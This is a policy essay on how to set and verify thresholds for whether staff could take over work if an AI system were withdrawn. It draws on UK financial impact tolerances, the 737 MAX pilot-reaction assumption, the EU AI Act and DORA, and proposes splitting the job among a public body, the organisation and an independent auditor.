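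The benefits office cannot use any of these models to work out when its pass expires, but simple arithmetic shows why a narrow pass does not last. If officers' pace fell by 5% each quarter, those who managed 900 decisions a day in one annual drill would manage about 733 in the next. To still manage 900 after a year, they would need to reach about 1,105 in the first drill. The 5% is invented, and the office can get a real figure only by testing the same skills repeatedly. Small tests will not reveal a gradual decline, because with 400 audits in each of two drills, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% could easily be chance.

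A reasonable starting rule is that a pass expires after a year, or after any major change if that comes sooner. Three months after the drill, the office could give officers a set of difficult test claims with known answers. If Krakauer's curve is roughly right, most of any loss of skill would have appeared by then. A clear decline would be a reason to increase the monthly practice and hold the next drill earlier. The office should also record how many claims each officer decides by hand. In 2016, government auditors found that the US aviation regulator had encouraged pilots to fly manually but had no good way to determine how often they did.

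## Who should set the thresholds

The benefits office chose its own pass marks, and that choice largely determined its result. Whatever limit the office sets on waiting time, 1,000 claims arrive each day and officers decide 900. The backlog reaches a three-day limit on day 4, a five-day limit on day 22 and a ten-day limit on day 67, with all limits measured in working days. A manager who wanted to avoid a bad result could therefore choose the ten-day limit.

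### What each candidate knows and wants

Five parties could plausibly set the threshold. The motives in this table are inferred from each party's position, and an individual manager or official may well resist them.

| Candidate | What it knows best | Gain from a loose threshold | Gain from a strict threshold | Who bears the harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Its own staff, cases and systems | Lower staffing costs and an easy pass | A larger budget, or an excuse never to switch the AI off | Mostly claimants |
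| Its regulator | How similar organisations compare | Fewer disputes with those it oversees | Less blame when something fails | Claimants if it is too loose, the organisation if it is too strict |
| A standards body | Practice across many countries | Wider adoption of its standard | A reputation for rigour | Users wherever the standard applies |
| People who depend on the service | When a delay starts to hurt | Slightly lower taxes or prices | Better service, mostly at others' expense | Themselves |
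| The AI supplier | How the AI fails and when it will be retired | Customers buy AI without paying for human backup | People look inadequate, so customers buy a second AI | Its customers and their users |

Even an honest organisation tends to notice harm to itself first. The PRA gives the example of a firm that looks after securities for investment managers. The firm judges that its customers would suffer after six hours of disruption, because they could no longer settle their trades, but that its own soundness would be at risk only after eight. Both figures may be right, because they measure harm to different parties. If the firm considered only itself, it would set the threshold at eight hours and leave its customers exposed for two.

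Claimants know best when a late payment means missed rent, but they don't know what a faster service would cost, and those with savings can wait longer than those without. It makes more sense to ask them for evidence than to let them set the threshold. Even well-organised users often have too little say. In 2024 Sasha Mills, who oversees payment systems and clearing houses at the Bank of England, said these institutions should involve their users and the wider market more when setting tolerances (PYMNTS, *BoE Urges UK Payment Firms to Upgrade Operational Resilience*). Those users are largely banks. Benefit claimants have far less influence, so the office would have to go and ask them.

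The supplier has the weakest claim to set the thresholds. It can profit whether they are too high or too low, and it never meets the claimants. It still has valuable information, particularly about how long a model will remain available.

### Tolerances that firms set themselves

British banks and insurers set their own impact tolerances, the limits on tolerable disruption to a service. Each firm's board must approve the tolerances and review them regularly, along with a written self-assessment. The PRA expects the board as a whole to know enough to challenge managers, but does not require every member to be a technical expert. If a test suggests that the firm would exceed its tolerance in some scenario, the board must judge whether that is acceptable and be ready to explain its reasoning to supervisors.

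This arrangement leaves the decision to the people who know the firm, while supervisors can compare firms. Mackinnon (2022), then at the PRA, reported in *What will operational resilience look like going forward* that firms' tolerances for CHAPS payments ranged from two days to two weeks. These were the points at which firms thought a disruption would threaten their own safety and soundness. Some of the variation may have been justified, because a large bank and a small one can survive different delays, but it was wide enough for Mackinnon to promise "challenging conversations". A board that saw only its own figure would have had no reason to think it unusual.

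Firms had until 31 March 2025 to show that they could stay within their tolerances. That February, Mills (2025) told payment systems and clearing houses in *Financial Market Infrastructure (FMI) regulation in a changing world* that they still had work to do. A year after the deadline, the FCA's *Operational resilience* (2026) described good progress across all areas of the rules but acknowledged that many firms would struggle to stay within tolerance after a severe cyber-attack or a major outage at a supplier.

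The more specific criticisms concern the evidence behind the tolerances. According to Covington's *UK operational resilience rules* (2026), a law firm's summary of the FCA's findings, some firms had not made clear when a disruption would harm consumers and when it would threaten the markets. An outsider can hardly check a limit without knowing which harm it is meant to prevent. Other firms claimed they could recover from any disruption but did not show that they had tested this properly. The FCA questioned whether their boards had enough assurance to approve that claim.

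The PRA reached a similar view of testing. Gerken and Wallis (2026), in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision*, told banks to improve their testing, and Truran and Khan (2026), in *Insurance Supervision*, told insurers the same. Neither letter updates the range of tolerances that Mackinnon described, so the public cannot tell from them whether the two-week tolerances are still in use.

Letting organizations set their own thresholds therefore works only as well as the scrutiny those thresholds then receive. A board can approve a weak threshold in good faith if managers give it weak evidence, and so can a supervisor who reads only the organization's self-assessment.

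### A two-hour aim for everyone

A standards body can prevent such differences by setting the same figure for everyone. In 2012, international committees of central banks and securities regulators published the *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*, which apply to payment systems, clearing houses and similar institutions. The *Principles* state that an operator should design its continuity plan so that critical computer systems can resume within two hours of a disruption. The plan should also let the operator complete the day's settlement by the end of the day, even in extreme circumstances.

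The two-hour aim is older than the principles. American regulators adopted it in 2003 as a goal for the most important clearing and settlement organisations, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 had shown how much of the financial system depended on a few buildings in New York. Two hours is a demanding but understandable target for an operator that loses a building and can switch to another site. Switching may not help if data is corrupted, because the second site may hold the same corrupted data. In their 2016 guidance on cyber-attacks, the committees kept the two-hour aim but told operators to use judgement about resuming, since a hasty restart could spread the damage.

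A common figure makes failures visible. In 2022 the committees reported that a small number of institutions still had no cyber recovery plans that would meet the aim, and called this a serious concern. If each institution had chosen its own figure, some could have passed by choosing a longer one. But adopting the principles is easier than meeting them. The Bank of England (2026) reports that an international review gave Britain the highest rating for all the relevant principles on payment systems, but that review covered the country's legal and supervisory framework and did not measure how long recovery took.

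The two-hour aim is for computer systems, so it cannot serve as a pass mark for a withdrawal drill. A single time set by a standards body for people to resume the work would suit some functions badly. Two hours may be too long for emergency calls and needlessly short for an annual review of benefit awards. A standard way of measuring "time to resume" would be more useful, because the term would then mean the same thing in every office.

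### A limit for the whole system

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, has set a tolerance for the system rather than for individual firms. It expects the system to be able to complete critical payments by the end of the day they are due, even in a severe but plausible disruption (Bank of England, *Financial Stability in Focus*, 2024). Firms that are important to financial stability must take this into account when they set their own tolerances for payments.

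A limit of this kind deals with a problem that no single organisation can see. Suppose ten benefits offices each plan to borrow officers from a neighbour if their AI fails. Each office might pass a drill held on its own. But if all ten use the same AI and its supplier withdraws it, they will all need their own officers and have none to lend. Only a body responsible for all ten would think to test them together.

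After a 2022 exercise in which data in a retail payment system became corrupted, the committee kept its end-of-day expectation but recognised that rushing to meet it could sometimes do more harm than missing it. Liz Oakes, a member of the committee, said in May 2026 that firms should prepare and test other ways to reduce the harm in such cases. The committee has considered setting tolerances for vital services beyond payments, and the European Systemic Risk Board has been working on a similar idea, which it calls a "systemic impact tolerance objective".

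### The reaction time assumed for the 737 MAX

An official threshold can also rest on a mistaken belief about people. Boeing designed the 737 MAX with software, called MCAS, that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. A faulty sensor could trigger MCAS at the wrong moment, and Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would promptly recognise and correct the problem.

According to the final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. But in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and had described the result as catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing withheld this from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the 737 MAX. Two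 of the aircraft crashed after MCAS activated wrongly, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people.

In a September 2019 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the assumption. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the movement MCAS caused, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would trigger MCAS. In the real flights, that failure also made the control column shake and produced warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had several problems to interpret at once. Neither accident crew reacted as Boeing had assumed, nor did the crew of an earlier flight that had the same fault and landed safely. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make Boeing account for all the alerts pilots might face together, and that the FAA develop better ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond.

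Indonesia's investigators concluded that the assumptions were consistent with industry guidelines but turned out to be incorrect. They also listed other contributing factors, including the system's reliance on a single sensor and the lack of information about MCAS in the pilots' manuals, so assuming a more realistic reaction time might not have prevented the crashes by itself.

One slow response in a simulator was a good reason to test more pilots, though it did not establish how long pilots usually take. The FAA could not ask for more tests because it did not know about the result. It had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. For nuclear plants, the NRC requires ordinary crews to demonstrate an action in realistic conditions before anyone relies on it, a safeguard that Boeing's certification lacked. A public body that assumes benefits officers can take over within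 a day should have to test that assumption the same way.

### What AI rules require

Current AI rules mostly set no numerical threshold, which avoids the risk of setting a wrong one. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to decide not to use the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with a stop button or similar means. The article's only figure concerns a different matter, which is how many people (at least two) must separately confirm certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them.

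The Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, so it would cover agents like those at the benefits office. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But an office could have a working stop button and a well-trained supervisor and still have nobody who could decide 900 claims the next day.

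The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, is more relevant. Firms need exit plans for technology services that support their critical or important functions, which would normally include an AI model that a supplier provides online. They must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting their business or reducing service quality for clients, and they must test the plans sufficiently. However, a plan may move the work to another supplier or bring it in-house, so a firm can comply by replacing one AI with another. DORA also requires firms to set their own recovery time and recovery point objectives, but it doesn't specify how long people must manage without the AI.

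British supervisors take a similar approach. Gerken and Wallis expect banks to maintain and test exit plans, including plans for leaving a supplier under stress. They warn banks not to rely solely on suppliers' assurances, but do not say how long a bank should be able to cope.

Government exercise guides are less demanding. *Test your scenario* (2026), from the Australian government's National AI Centre, describes a 60-minute discussion for three to five people. Its scenarios concern a chatbot that misleads customers, a recruitment tool that may be unfair, and a grant application with inaccurate citations. These scenarios are useful for finding out who is responsible for what, but none requires staff to do the AI's work. The facilitator instructions describe the session as "about learning, not assessment", so participants cannot pass or fail.

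Leaving out a numerical threshold is defensible in laws that cover everything from medical devices to job applications. But it means an organisation can follow all of these rules without learning whether its people could take a function back.

### The British exchange on AI stress tests

In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the finance ministry and the Bank of England, accused the authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach. It recommended that the Bank and the FCA run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. It also wanted the Treasury to bring the major AI and cloud providers under direct oversight as "critical third parties" by the end of the year.

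Breeden (2026), in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, replied for the Bank on 1 April. Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the "wait and see" description but agreed that stress tests were valuable, and described three kinds of work:

- The Bank is analysing scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and financial markets, including the risks to financial stability.
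- It is working to include AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests of the financial system.
- With foreign counterparts, it is developing simulations of AI agents that trade in markets, to learn when they might all buy or sell together and make a crisis worse.

Breeden describes no test in which banks switch off their AI and have people do the work, but the committee had asked about market shocks, a different danger. The Bank also had a reason not to treat dependence on AI as urgent, because the Financial Policy Committee had found no sign that firms were using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system. It did warn that the risks could grow quickly.

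The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026), a blog on financial regulation. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said she was pleased that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent" but perplexed by the Treasury's "apparent inertia" (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*). The Treasury had said only that it expected to make its first decisions on critical third parties during 2026. The Prudential Regulation Authority (2026) also expected the first designations later in the year.

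The nearest thing to a withdrawal test may be an exercise about cloud computing. Oakes explained that two of the Bank's regular exercises would share a scenario in 2026, a worldwide disruption at a cloud provider. One is a simulation for around 40 of the most important financial institutions. The other is a voluntary, desk-based stress test in which firms report how they would respond. Many AI models run on cloud services, so the scenario could well deprive firms of AI too. But a bank that reports how its staff would cope is only estimating, because the staff do not have to process any cases. The committee plans to publish findings from the stress test in summer 2027.

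If supervisors don't test for AI dependence until it threatens the system, the necessary skills may already be gone. Supervisors could ask a few banks now to record a baseline for work that AI is about to take over, even if they never set a pass mark.

### A division of roles

No single candidate has both the knowledge and the right incentives, so they might share the job. A public body would set the limit on harm, the organisation would set a tighter target for itself, and an independent party would measure the results.

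For the benefits office, the public body might decide that no claimant should wait more than five working days and that at most 6% of decisions may be wrong. A legislature or an independent regulator would be better placed to set these limits than the ministry that pays for the office's staff, provided it took evidence from claimants first. The ministry should not set them, because looser limits would save it money.

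The office would then choose an internal target that gave it time to act. Training a new officer takes ten working days, and the wait would reach the five-day limit on day 22. A target of three and a half days would give a warning during day 9, which is early enough. A four-day target would be too late because, with officers deciding 900 claims a day, it corresponds to a backlog of 3,600, which the office would reach on day 13, nine working days before the limit. The public body probably doesn't know how long training takes, so the office should set the target itself.

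The independent party might be a public auditor or reviewers from another benefits office. It would keep the log of times, draw the random sample of decisions and hold the answers to the test claims. It would send the results to the office and the public body at the same time. The public body should choose and pay the independent party, because a party that depends on the office for its next contract has a reason to be lenient.

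The AI supplier would not set any of the thresholds, but it should have to disclose information the others need, such as planned retirement dates and known types of error. In British finance, a firm remains responsible if a supplier's failure causes it to exceed its tolerance. The same rule should apply to the benefits office, because otherwise it could blame the supplier for every missed payment.

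### Objections to dividing the roles

A regulator knows far less about the work than the people who do it, so it may choose a limit that is impossible to meet or that protects nobody. This is a serious problem if the regulator prescribes staffing levels or the order in which officers take claims, but a limit on harm requires less operational detail. To set the five-day limit, a public body needs to know when claimants start missing meals or rent, and it can learn that from surveys, advice charities and past delays. It can also compare many offices, as the PRA did with CHAPS tolerances. If there is little evidence, it could set a provisional limit and revise it after the first drills.

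Cost is a harder objection. If the office had to meet the five-day limit for as long as the AI stayed off, its officers would need to decide another 100 claims a day, an increase of 11%. Training people and keeping them in practice for an event that may never happen could take money from other services. Independent measurement would add to the cost, since one reviewer auditing 1,600 decisions at 20 minutes each would need about 533 hours, or more than 13 weeks of full-time work.

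Some of this can be reduced. The public body could apply the arrangement only to functions where delay or error does serious harm, much as the PRA expects firms to keep their lists of important services relatively short. The office's own staff could carry out most of the audit if the independent party drew the sample and rechecked part of it. Rechecking 200 decisions would take about 67 hours and would expose a reviewer who approved everything, though probably not one who occasionally missed an error.

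Sometimes the reserve will cost more than it is worth, as the CAA's panel concluded about employing 200 extra people to enter flight plans by hand. The public body can then set a looser limit, but it should say openly that people will have to wait longer and explain why. The organisation should not be allowed to loosen the limit privately.

The PRA is moving all banks from annual formal review meetings to meetings every two years, partly to reduce the burden on them. An AI system may change several times between meetings, so a drill due after a major change should not wait for the next meeting.

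A common limit can also spread one mistake to everybody, as the four-second assumption did. An organisation's tighter target offers some protection, but not much if the public limit is far too loose. The public body should publish the assumptions behind each limit and the evidence for them so others can challenge them. Organisations should have to report any test that contradicts one of those assumptions, even if they ran it for their own purposes.

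That last duty conflicts with the sensible principle that people admit mistakes more readily when nobody is grading them. The Australian guide calls for a no-blame discussion for this reason. Oakes often saw capable people fail to act in real emergencies because they feared blame. If every practice session could lead to a penalty, managers would hold fewer sessions and make them easier.

The benefits office could keep most practice informal and count only one scheduled drill a year towards its pass. But the test pilot's ten-second response also came from an internal test, and the problem was that it was kept private. A reasonable compromise would require the office to report what practice showed without identifying individuals. If officers needed three days to regain access to the claims system, the public body would learn how long it took but not who had forgotten a password.
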